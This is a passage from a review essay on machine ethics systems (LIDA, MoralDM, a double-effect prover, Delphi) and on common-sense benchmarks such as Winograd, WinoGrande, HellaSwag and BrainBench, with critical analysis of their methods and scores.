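Learning could improve LIDA's moral judgement or make it worse. If the rule against stealing comes up often enough in similar cases, LIDA may form a more specific rule, "don't copy software without a licence", with bad feelings attached that can suppress the proposal to copy before any argument starts. But LIDA also strengthens actions that turn out as expected. An agent that copied the software and got away with it would learn to do so again, unless its designers had made it count the wrongful copying itself as a bad outcome.

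All of this is only a design. An earlier program, IDA, found new postings for sailors in the US Navy, but LIDA was only partly implemented. It had no model of other people's beliefs and intentions, and its designers had yet to write the codelets that would notice morally relevant information. Wallach and colleagues do not report running the Photoshop example or testing LIDA's moral judgement in any other way. They say a complete LIDA would have to be built and tested before anyone could tell whether it had enough moral sense.

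### MoralDM and the food convoy

MoralDM is a working program, and its builders compared its answers with people's. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) takes its main example from a psychology experiment. A convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants preferred not to divert it. Some psychologists attribute such answers to protected values (also called sacred values), which people refuse to trade away whatever the consequences.

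A person first rewrites the story in simplified English for MoralDM. A language program, with some human help, then turns this version into formal statements about events, people and causes. MoralDM also has 1.2 million facts from the research edition of Cyc as background knowledge. It scores each choice by subtracting the lives lost from the lives saved, so diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900 and doing nothing scores −900.

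Next, MoralDM checks whether a choice violates a protected value, such as the value against causing a death. If it does, MoralDM becomes less sensitive to numbers. It treats two amounts A and B as close when

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).

The amounts 1,000 and 900 differ by 100. They count as different if k = 0.05, which makes the limit 50, but as close if k = 0.2, which makes it 200. A protected value raises k. The causal structure of the story can also change k, for example when the harm is indirect.

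MoralDM takes the option with the higher score unless there is a protected value and the scores are close. In that case, it takes the option that does not violate the value. For the convoy, Dehghani and colleagues report that the scores were close, so MoralDM selected inaction.

The published arithmetic doesn't support this. MoralDM starts with k = 0 here, and the printed formula for the adjustment also gives 0, but the example uses 1. Even with k = 1, the scores differ by 1,800 and the limit is 900, so MoralDM should treat them as different and divert the convoy. The mistake may be in the paper rather than the program.

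MoralDM also compares each new case with cases it has already solved. In one of these, a road safety programme saves 50 lives a year. Moving its funds to another area would save 200 lives there, but the first 50 would be lost. MoralDM uses structural analogy, which matches the relations in the two stories and gives less weight to surface details such as trucks or roads. Here, the order to the convoy corresponds to the transfer of funds, and the first camp to the first area. Since the solution to the earlier case was not to move the money, the analogy suggests leaving the convoy alone. When several old cases are similar enough, MoralDM goes with the majority, and if the analogies and the rules disagree, it follows the rules.

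Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched what participants in the original studies had chosen. MoralDM answered all eight scenarios correctly in their first test and eleven of twelve in the second. In the second test, the rules alone gave eight correct answers and the analogies alone gave eleven. Analogies filled three of the four gaps in the rules. One of the four gaps was in a scenario about settlements, where MoralDM had no rule that land could be a protected value for Israelis.

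The scores are less impressive than they look. The language program could not translate eight of the twelve scenarios in the second test, so the researchers encoded them by hand. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) later noted that, apart from eight that resembled trolley problems, all their dilemmas from psychology experiments had "do nothing" as the right answer. If those with that answer include the twelve in the second test, as seems likely, a program that always chose "do nothing" would have answered them all correctly and beaten MoralDM.

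### Telling similar dilemmas apart

Blass and Forbus used the eight trolley-like problems for a harder test. In one, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests unless someone throws it onto the patio, where it will kill one. In another, someone can save the nine by throwing one guest onto the bomb. People generally accept the first action and reject the second. One explanation is the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but not as the means of preventing it.

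The eight problems form four pairs of this kind. Analogy can easily give the wrong answer to them, because the case most like the patio has the opposite answer. Blass and Forbus merged similar solved cases into generalisations, so that details such as bombs and trolleys count for less. With seven solved cases in memory, the new version answered all eight problems correctly when it used generalisations, but only 75 per cent when it used the separate cases.

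But the program had a lot of help. Hand-written rules first determined whether an action violated a protected value and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Each solved case also came with its answer and a formal statement of the reasons for it. Finally, a consistency check rejected any analogy that contradicted the known facts, so the program could only give the right answer or none.

Blass and Forbus correctly say that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly, but the program had already been given the distinction on which the principle depends. They call the results preliminary, though the experiment at least shows why a machine that learns from moral stories needs to use more than their surface features.

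### Double effect as a set of conditions

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) state the doctrine in full in a logic that extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t, and O(a, t, σ, φ) means that a ought to bring about φ in situation σ. Γ stands for all the statements given to the program, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

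They apply the principle to two trolley cases. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2. In the switch case, the agent can send it onto another track, where it will kill P3. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 in front of it, which will stop the trolley and kill P3.

| Condition for an action α | In symbols | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: nothing forbids the action | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, not doing α) | Holds | Holds |
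| F2: the net benefit exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ net benefit > γ | Holds | Holds |
| F3a: the agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, good effect) | Holds | Holds |
| F3b: the agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, bad effect) | Holds | Holds |
| F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(bad effect, good effect) | Holds | Fails |

For F2, each death counts as −1. One person dies if the agent acts and two die if it does nothing, so acting has a net gain of 1, above the threshold of 0.5. For F3a, the programmers state that the agent ought to save P1 and P2, and the program uses the agent's knowledge of the situation and its belief in that duty to derive the intention to save them. F3b holds because nothing in Γ proves that the agent wants P3 dead.

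Only F4 separates the cases. The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". To test for it, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. Without P3, the switch still diverts the trolley, and P1 and P2 live, so P3's death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, nothing stops the trolley if P3 is missing, so the death counts as a means and the program rejects the push. The simulations and proofs for both cases took about four seconds in total. (As printed, F1 has one "not" too many, and the formula for ▷ keeps the statements it ought to remove. The table and this description follow the paper's wording instead.)

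The test for a means is crude. It removes P3 altogether, not just P3's death, although P3's body stops the trolley and would do so even if P3 survived. It also gives strange results when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. Suppose a nurse vaccinates a child, whose arm will be sore for a day. If the program removes every statement about the child, nobody becomes immune. Taken literally, the definition makes the sore arm a means to immunity, so F4 rules out the vaccination. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and acknowledge that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object.

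The informal version has a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way. The program leaves this condition out because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances. The program also cannot handle uncertainty, such as a one in three chance that the switch is stuck.

The food convoy shows how much the choice of principle matters. Diverting it to the second camp results in 900 fewer deaths. The deaths in the first camp are a side effect, since the food would save people in the second camp even if the first were empty. Double effect therefore permits diverting the convoy unless some rule forbids it, but MoralDM did not select that option. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because people may choose not to do something that is permissible. But an aid agency would get different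 advice from the two programs, and neither program can determine which advice is better.

### Starting from theory or from examples

Wallach and colleagues call a design top-down if the programmer writes algorithms to apply an ethical theory or a set of rules. In a bottom-up design, the program acquires its standards through learning, development or simulated evolution. The double-effect prover is top-down. MoralDM is mostly top-down too, but its store of solved cases grows with experience. LIDA combines learned feelings with explicit rules, so it is a mix of the two.

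Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object that a purely bottom-up system tries to derive what people ought to do from what they do. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks. Choosing better teachers does not fully solve the problem, because professional ethicists' judgements also vary with irrelevant factors. Whoever selects the examples still needs an independent standard for choosing them.

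That objection also applies to MoralDM, even though people wrote its rules by hand. MoralDM's answer about the convoy, which lets 900 more people die, counts as correct because most participants gave it. Matching participants' answers is a sensible test for a psychological model, but it gives little reason to act on them.

Kim and colleagues propose that logic should supply the principles and machine learning the facts. Suppose a hospital's software plans to tell Anna's manager about her illness, and a principle forbids sharing medical information without consent. Logic turns the principle into a factual question, whether Anna has consented, and a learned system looks for the answer in her records and messages. The plan is acceptable only if she has consented. This separates "is" from "ought", but the learned system still has to recognise consent. If Anna wrote "I suppose he'll have to find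 out sometime", much of the moral difficulty lies in deciding whether that counts as consent.

Olson and Forbus, in *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, keep the same distinction in a system that learns norms from ordinary language. They treat "you should not cheat" and "people often cheat" as different types of norm and record how acceptable a behaviour is separately from how common it is. A teacher can then tell the system that cheating is widespread without implying that it is acceptable.

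Bottom-up designs have the advantage of breadth. Wallach and colleagues thought the technology of their day limited these designs, but allowed that a breakthrough in machine learning might change this, as language models arguably have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes systems such as Delphi that learn from large collections of human judgements, and notes that explicit rules often work poorly in complex situations. This is because applying almost any moral theory takes a great deal of knowledge about people and the effects of actions, as Wallach and colleagues had already recognised.

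Designs that mix rules with learning can have the weaknesses of both. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that some of them, including the one by Wallach and colleagues, combine rigid rules with opaque learning and have no coherent moral framework to connect them. This seems fair in LIDA's case. If a rule and a strong feeling conflict, the outcome depends on their strengths and on the timer, and no theory explains why these factors should decide it.

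Recent mixed designs are meant to give the explicit part more control. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that an agent trained only on numerical rewards for outcomes tends towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. It therefore adds a component that reasons about the agent's obligations. This addresses a bias in the training method, but someone still has to specify which reasons count and which take priority.

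### Who chooses the theory

The choice of theory is the most obvious weakness of top-down designs, and designers have several replies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that double effect avoids disputes between ethical theories, because people of many backgrounds follow it in experiments and many legal systems rely on it. However, Blass and Forbus note that later findings seem to contradict the idea that human judgement follows the distinction between means and side effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite a study in which people judged moral situations differently when a robot was involved, so people may not want machines to follow the same principle they expect of each other.

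In a supplement to *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus imagine a self-driving car that is about to cross a narrow bridge when a child runs in front of it. The car can hit the child or go over a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that reasonable people would make different choices, and that the passenger should decide, not the software engineers. In *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, Blass proposes a system that would learn an individual's norms through interaction.

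This respects disagreement, but the child also has an interest in the decision and gets no say. Blass and Forbus make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, who should not be able to program machines to harm others. Whoever decides who falls under that exception needs a moral standard that doesn't come from the user.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects to giving a machine a fixed list of moral axioms, because a machine that cannot criticise its axioms cannot take part in moral argument about them. It instead formalises Kant's principle of universal law, which tests whether everyone could act on the same rule. The principle doesn't mention specific acts such as lying or killing, so the designer doesn't have to list forbidden actions in advance. This makes it more flexible than a list, although the designer still chooses Kant's theory for the machine.

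Some philosophers doubt that the term "moral agent" fits any of these programs. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that weak definitions credit a machine with an ethics even if it does no reflection, while strong ones may exclude every current machine. The double-effect prover is an explicit ethical agent under Moor's generous definition because it works out its verdicts from a stated principle, but it can't evaluate whether that principle is a good one.

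### Few cases, prepared in advance

The tests also use few scenarios. MoralDM was tested on eight cases and then twelve, Blass and Forbus used eight, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used two. Nearly all of these scenarios offer two options with known results. A real dilemma at work rarely comes with a list of the options and the number of people each would harm. *ApplE* (2025), which proposes a structured vocabulary for ethical theories and the events they apply to, likewise describes successful implementations so far as narrow in scope.

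Dehghani and colleagues knew that researchers can shape a formal description, even unintentionally, until the program gives the desired answer, so they used a language program shared with other projects and background facts from Cyc. This was a good precaution where it worked, but people still rewrote the stories before the program processed them. The original convoy story includes the fact that aeroplanes cannot be used, while the simplified version omits it. Whoever rewrote the story had already recognised that this fact served only to rule out another option. Blass and Forbus similarly had to add by hand that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die.

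Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that their conditions can also work as a checking layer on top of another system, even a neural network, if that system reveals its intentions and the actions it regards as forbidden. The intentions are needed because the same action can pass or fail depending on them. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One car was trying to save the person, but the other has learned to like killing dogs, so only the first complies with double effect.

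This would extend explicit checks to much more capable systems, but the conditions are hard to meet. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that nobody can verify a system when only its inputs and actions are visible, and that asking it for its intentions means trusting it to answer honestly. F3b is especially weak here because it holds whenever the program cannot prove a bad intention, so the car passes if nobody has recorded that it likes killing dogs.

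Noticing morally relevant facts is harder still. The double-effect prover treats death as bad because someone assigned it a value of −1, and MoralDM recognises protected values because someone stored them and wrote rules to detect them. In ordinary life, people have to notice that a joke humiliated a colleague or that a patient agreed only because she was frightened. Wallach and colleagues reply that LIDA's designers can keep adding codelets for morally relevant factors, starting with facial expressions and tones of voice. That may well be possible, but a person would first have to recognise each factor and then work out how a program could detect it.

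## Benchmark tests of common sense

MoralDM's builders tested it on about twenty stories, many of which they had encoded by hand. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually far more than twenty, with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can use it to test any system. The best-known benchmark for common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to.

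### A pronoun that grammar cannot settle

Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about why a council would refuse a permit.

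In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with such pairs, and called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Several of them had helped create the test, and Kocijan wrote the first program that did much better than chance on it.

The rules exclude pairs that a program could solve just by knowing which words go together. They rule out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant. They also rule out a racing car that passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue other than the changed word, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is right only half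 the time, no better than guessing. In most studies, people score between 90 and 96 per cent on questions of this kind.

In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that beat it without understanding anything. Bickley and Torgler made much the same complaint about machine learning eleven years later.

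### From chance to 90 per cent

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016, with six systems and 60 pronoun problems. Most of the systems used explicit knowledge, but their builders had supplied only what the published examples required, and those systems did no better than chance on new problems. A neural network won with 58 per cent of its answers correct.

In 2019, Arpit Sharma designed a reasoning program that solved 84.2 per cent of 285 Winograd sentences when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the relevant background facts. When an automatic parser did the translation, the program solved fewer than half. The reasoning worked, but the program couldn't get from English to the right facts. EMA and MoralDM also depended on people for that step.

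*A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) argues that there is too much common sense knowledge to store in advance, and proposes searching the web for each question instead. Kocijan and colleagues credit a rule-based system that works this way with the first better-than-chance score, 57.1 per cent, on a standard set of 273 sentences.

Language models needed no translation step. One of Levesque's examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." A program can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and use a language model to calculate the probability of "is too large" after each. If the probability is 0.02 after "the trophy" and 0.005 after "the suitcase", the program chooses the trophy.

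This method reached 63.7 per cent on the 273 sentences in 2018. In May 2019, Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 per cent by giving a model called BERT extra training on pronouns. That November, another group reached 90.1 per cent by training a similar model on tens of thousands of new questions in the same style. GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent in 2020 without any such extra training or hand-coded facts about everyday objects.

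Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to think a program would need common sense to pass the test. They had assumed that a machine must solve the problem the way a person does. The test was also flawed, because ordinary word associations give away the answer in 37 of its 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice.

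These flaws are good reasons not to treat a score of 90 per cent as proof of common sense. They offer less support for systems with explicit knowledge, which still scored at chance in 2016 even though most of the flaws made the test easier.

### Larger sets of questions

The group that reached 90.1 per cent had collected its questions for WinoGrande, a replacement for the Winograd Schema Challenge. Crowd workers (people paid small sums for short online tasks) wrote about 44,000 sentences. The researchers then repeatedly trained simple classifiers on parts of the set and discarded sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, assuming these contained a giveaway. This left 12,282 questions. People scored 94 per cent and the best model at first scored 79.1 per cent, but by 2021 a model had reached about 91 per cent.

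The filter often deleted only one sentence of a pair, so more than half of the remaining questions lack the second sentence that made the original test hard to game. Some questions are also badly designed. One states that the tables were round and the tablecloths square, then asks which were square.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes the start of an everyday activity and offers four possible endings, three of them written by a machine. A filter kept wrong endings that fooled models but looked silly to people. People scored above 95 per cent and models below 48. Models had reached nearly human scores on an earlier version when BERT came out.

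Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet, a store of explicit statements contributed by the public. They gave crowd workers one concept and several others that had the same relation to it, and asked for questions that would distinguish between the related concepts. For example, a worker given "kettle" and three places to find one might ask where someone would boil a kettle over an open fire. This produced 12,247 questions. Although the questions came from a symbolic resource, researchers mostly used them to test neural networks.

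Common-sense benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models from people. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading language models are close to human performance on most of these tests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now take only months to master evaluations that were meant to stay difficult for years.

### Tests for infants and tests for adults

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned its Machine Common Sense programme around two very different kinds of test. For the first, Gunning (2018) proposed in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* to compare programs with children up to 18 months old in what they know about objects, agents and places. Babies can't answer questions, but they show surprise when something impossible happens. If a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen lifts to reveal nothing, a baby who knows that hidden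 objects still exist will be surprised. A program would watch videos of similar events and output a measure of how unexpected each one was, which researchers could compare with the babies' reactions. Harder tests would require it to learn how a new object behaves or to solve a problem in a simulated room.

The other examination would test for the general knowledge of an average adult, using crowd-sourced questions from the Allen Institute for AI about everyday events, social situations and physical objects.

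Gunning left the choice of method open. For the infant tests, teams could build in the initial knowledge or have the program learn everything, using symbols, probabilities, neural networks or a mixture. For the adult tests, they could even write the knowledge by hand. Teams could have used a cognitive architecture for either set of tests. Gunning expected more from learning, because he thought the sharply defined symbols of systems such as Cyc never quite match human concepts.

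The concept paper came before the programme's experiments and contains no results. On the adult side, some of the programme's money went into writing test questions. *WinoGrande* (2019) lists the programme among its funders, and learned models soon got the top scores on it. Those scores are little evidence of how models would do on the infant side, where a program has to predict what it will see rather than choose between sentences.

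### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have responded to the high scores by writing questions that look easy but are likely to be answered wrongly in haste. One such test, SimpleBench, covers space, time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model answers each question five times. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in November 2025 with 76.4 per cent, and by June 2026 Claude Fable had reached 81.9 per cent. The human score is 83.7 per cent.

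SimpleBench presented this as a continuing human advantage, but the human figure comes from nine people. According to Tabbit, a website that collects benchmark figures, each of them answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. The margin of error is therefore about five points either way, even if all nine people were equally good. A gap of 1.8 points is within that margin, so SimpleBench no longer shows a clear difference. In September 2026, Tabbit also listed a score of 86 for Claude Fable 5.1, which would put it above the human figure, but marked the score as unverified.

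BrainBench, from March 2026, has 100 questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. People would usually walk such a short distance, but the correct answer is to drive because the car has to get there too. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it answers) scored highest, at 80.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7 per cent without extended thinking, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 39.7 per cent. On questions like the one about the car, the eight models averaged 40 per cent. GPT-4o and its smaller version scored zero on those questions, and the other six averaged about 53 per cent.

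Tang has no formal human baseline but expects that an average adult would find the questions trivial. Some are less clear-cut than he intends. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. The correct answer in the key is to call, but many people would google it on their phone using mobile data. Every model got the same three questions wrong every time, which may reflect a shared weakness or a mistake in the key.

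Tang also says that each model answered every question ten times, but he reports 300 responses per model, which is only three per question. The category results fit the lower figure. For instance, extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on the five simple physics questions by 26.7 points, which is four answers out of 15 and isn't possible with 50. A change of four answers is weak evidence for his suggestion that models can overthink such questions.

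The clearest remaining gap between people and models is in understanding pictures and video. In October 2026, Scale Labs and a start-up called Elorian presented Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark with 288 still scenes and 234 video clips. The questions include whether a car will fit between two parked ones, who in a room has unspoken authority, and what somebody intends to do. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that people scored 93.1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra led the 25 models with 53.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6. The article's claim that the top score is little better than guessing is hard to believe, because the median model scored 30.9.

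An analysis of more than 8,500 wrong answers attributed 94 per cent to errors in vision and only 5 per cent to errors in logic. More computing at the time of answering did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. These models may therefore know that people glance at whoever is in charge, but fail to see the glance. The split between vision and logic is probably less clean than the percentages suggest, because recognising which glance matters in a crowded room takes social knowledge. The result also does not favour cognitive architectures, which need perception as much as neural networks do.

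### Leaked questions, clues and wrong answers

A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, a problem called data contamination. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found 58.2 per cent of the Winograd questions in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, and about 30 per cent in The Pile, another such collection. WinoGrande's creators kept the answers to its test questions private, and searches found only about 1 per cent of its public validation questions online.

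To see how much memorisation mattered, Gevers and colleagues paraphrased WinoGrande's questions and compared a set that models were known to have seen with one they probably had not. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B, from 2023, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. But they found that memorisation had very little effect on WinoGrande scores, so something else must explain most of the drop. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The original method compares how probable the rest of the sentence is after each option, while the paraphrases put the blank at the end, so the new method compares how probable the options themselves are.

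Builders of explicit systems can also contaminate a test, as most of the 2016 entrants did with the published examples. But anyone who reads such a program can see what its builders put in, while few outsiders can search the training data of a current language model.

Clues in the wording damage HellaSwag more than leaks do. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the start of each story and left only the four endings. About 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. When Qwen 2.5 32B was given all four endings together, it picked the right one about 92 per cent of the time with the story and 70 per cent without it, while random guessing would get 25 per cent. The clues exist because an old and fairly weak language model wrote the wrong endings. By the researchers' count, 85 per cent of the questions include a wrong ending containing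 something utterly implausible, such as a car seat made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people checking a sample of its labels, also labelled 8 per cent of questions as having more than one correct ending and about 1 per cent as having a better answer than the official one. Such errors make the last few points of any score meaningless, because a model that reasoned perfectly could score below one that had learned the quirks of the answer key.

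### What a good score predicts

Even a flawed test can be useful if systems that do well on it also do well elsewhere. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared the scores of 23 models with public weights on four common-sense sets, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag, with their performance on eight other tasks, such as following a character's false belief, understanding an indirect request and recognising sarcasm. Because bigger models tend to do better at everything, the researchers also tested whether common-sense scores improved predictions based on a model's size and its results on grammar, science and mathematics questions.

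Scores on the four question sets clearly helped predict performance on two of the eight tasks: the false-belief task and one that asked whether a sequence of physical events was plausible. For the rest, the benefit was smaller, depended on how the researchers measured performance, or was absent. Scores on a set of social questions did not predict performance on social tasks especially well. Corrected versions of the four sets, with bad questions removed or reworded, predicted no better than the originals. The models were all fairly old, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and one of the eight tasks had only 31 questions, so the pattern may not hold for current systems. The results are still a reason not to treat a score of 91 per cent on WinoGrande as a measure of how much common sense a model has.

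Average scores also don't show whether a system fails on the same questions each time. On BrainBench, 80.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were correct, and it answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly every time. If its errors had been spread at random over three attempts, that second figure would have been only about 52 per cent. So it mostly got a given question either consistently right or consistently wrong. This is better for users than random error, provided they can find out which questions it gets wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark for this kind of reliability, with 544 elementary prompts that a model should get right every time, along with slight variations. Google reports significant progress over six months.

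### Answering and acting

Each of these tests also gives the system an explicit question to answer. Brachman and Levesque point out that outside a test, people spend most of the day in routines and need common sense when something unexpected interrupts one. A model may answer correctly, when asked, that the rental car has to go back to the agency, but an agent planning a day of errands has to notice without being asked that walking to the agency would leave the car at home.

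Kocijan and colleagues likewise doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can test common sense properly. They suggest longer tasks, such as doing an unfamiliar job from spoken instructions, and accept that these would be harder to score. They also note that the Winograd sentences never involve ethical matters such as how to share scarce resources, so even a perfect score would not show that a system can reason about ethics.

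None of the systems with scores in this section is a cognitive architecture, although an emphasis on action ought to suit cognitive architectures, whose designers have always cared about when an agent should stop and think. The explicit systems that Kocijan and colleagues describe were programs built to resolve pronouns using logic, web searches or optimisation, and the newer tests compare language models with one another. Somebody may have run Soar or ACT-R on one of these sets, but no such result has entered the debate.

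The lack of benchmark scores for cognitive architectures doesn't show that they lack common sense, because a system must understand English before multiple-choice questions in English can test anything else. Sharma's program suggests that an architecture entered as it stands might reason well if a person prepared the input, but do no better than chance otherwise. A language model could prepare the input instead, but the experimenters would then have to show how much the architecture added. For now, no benchmark result supports the claim that architectures handle common sense better than language models, which have a long series of results, although many of the tests are flawed.

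Gunning's infant tests would be a fairer way to compare cognitive architectures with large-scale machine learning. They require no English, allow built-in knowledge, and score what a system expects to happen next. Both kinds of system would need a way to turn video into objects, and Humanity's Sixth Sense suggests that the best machine-learning systems still miss much of what people see.

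## Comparisons with people on moral judgement and empathy

Most studies of moral questions use people as the standard, because researchers can't check a moral answer the way they can check a prediction about a video, against what happens next. Some count how often a model's verdicts match people's, and others ask people which of two answers they prefer. Neither method directly measures whether an answer is right.

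### A model trained on people's verdicts

Delphi is the best-known attempt to train a model on moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced it, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. A user types a short description of an action, and Delphi predicts how people would judge it. It answers "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

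Its developers started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Crowd workers, mostly educated white Americans, made the original judgements for earlier datasets. The total also includes variants that a program produced, for example by turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marking the second as wrong. People therefore presumably made well under 1.7 million of the judgements.

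Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 examples not seen in training, and three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible. By majority vote, the workers accepted 92.8 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 60.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They also report 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. This standard is looser than matching the Norm Bank's answer, because a question may have more than one plausible answer.

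The comparison favours Delphi because the test came from the same datasets used to train it. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples. Much of its deficit therefore came from prompts that didn't show what kind of answer the researchers wanted. The researchers tested GPT-4 without examples. In a separate test of how much data Delphi needed, it reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the Norm Bank (fewer than 2,000 judgements) and 93.2 per cent after training on all of it. The results support the claim that explicit moral training helped in 2021, but they are little guide to how a current model would do with a few examples.

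Delphi also handled added context well. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Whenever the context shifted people's judgements, Delphi's shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases the size of the shift matched too. This resembles a default rule with exceptions, though nobody wrote the exceptions down. Unlike MoralDM, Delphi worked directly from the English phrase, but MoralDM could show which protected value had decided a case.

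### What users found

When the public tried Delphi, some of its verdicts were hard to defend. Nautilus reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, its developers gave the example of running a red light, which should never be excused because someone is in a hurry. Users also found errors in its answers to queries such as "mass genocide for greater good". Delphi's answers reflected the French custom of greeting people with a kiss on the cheek, but it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

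To look for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 sentences, most often those about poor and homeless people. The wording may explain part of this, because poor people are often deprived of that right in practice, so the sentence can be read as false. When the sentences said "should have the right" instead, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent, though it was still higher for a few groups, including homeless people and people from North Korea.

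*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a more basic objection. Delphi learns the probability of a judgement given a situation, so at best its answers resemble a poll of the people who supplied the data. Nobody should expect it to learn a general sense of ethics. Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They present Delphi as a description of what some Americans think and say it is not ready to be an authority on how to live. They also argue that learning from many people's examples reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. This is partly true, but someone still has to choose whom to ask, and the crowd workers were a narrow group.

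### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs, starting with more training data. They took about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race or religion, and had annotators correct Delphi's answers. A model also trained on these corrected answers gave answers that conflicted with 0.7 per cent of the human-rights sentences, down from 1.3 per cent.

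The second was a hybrid system that adds explicit constraints. Given an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child", it generates paraphrases and splits the event into parts ("shooting a bear" and "save your child"). Delphi judges each of these. A set of rules adds further judgements, based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The system then looks for pairs of judgements that conflict and chooses which judgements to keep by maximising

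Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ.

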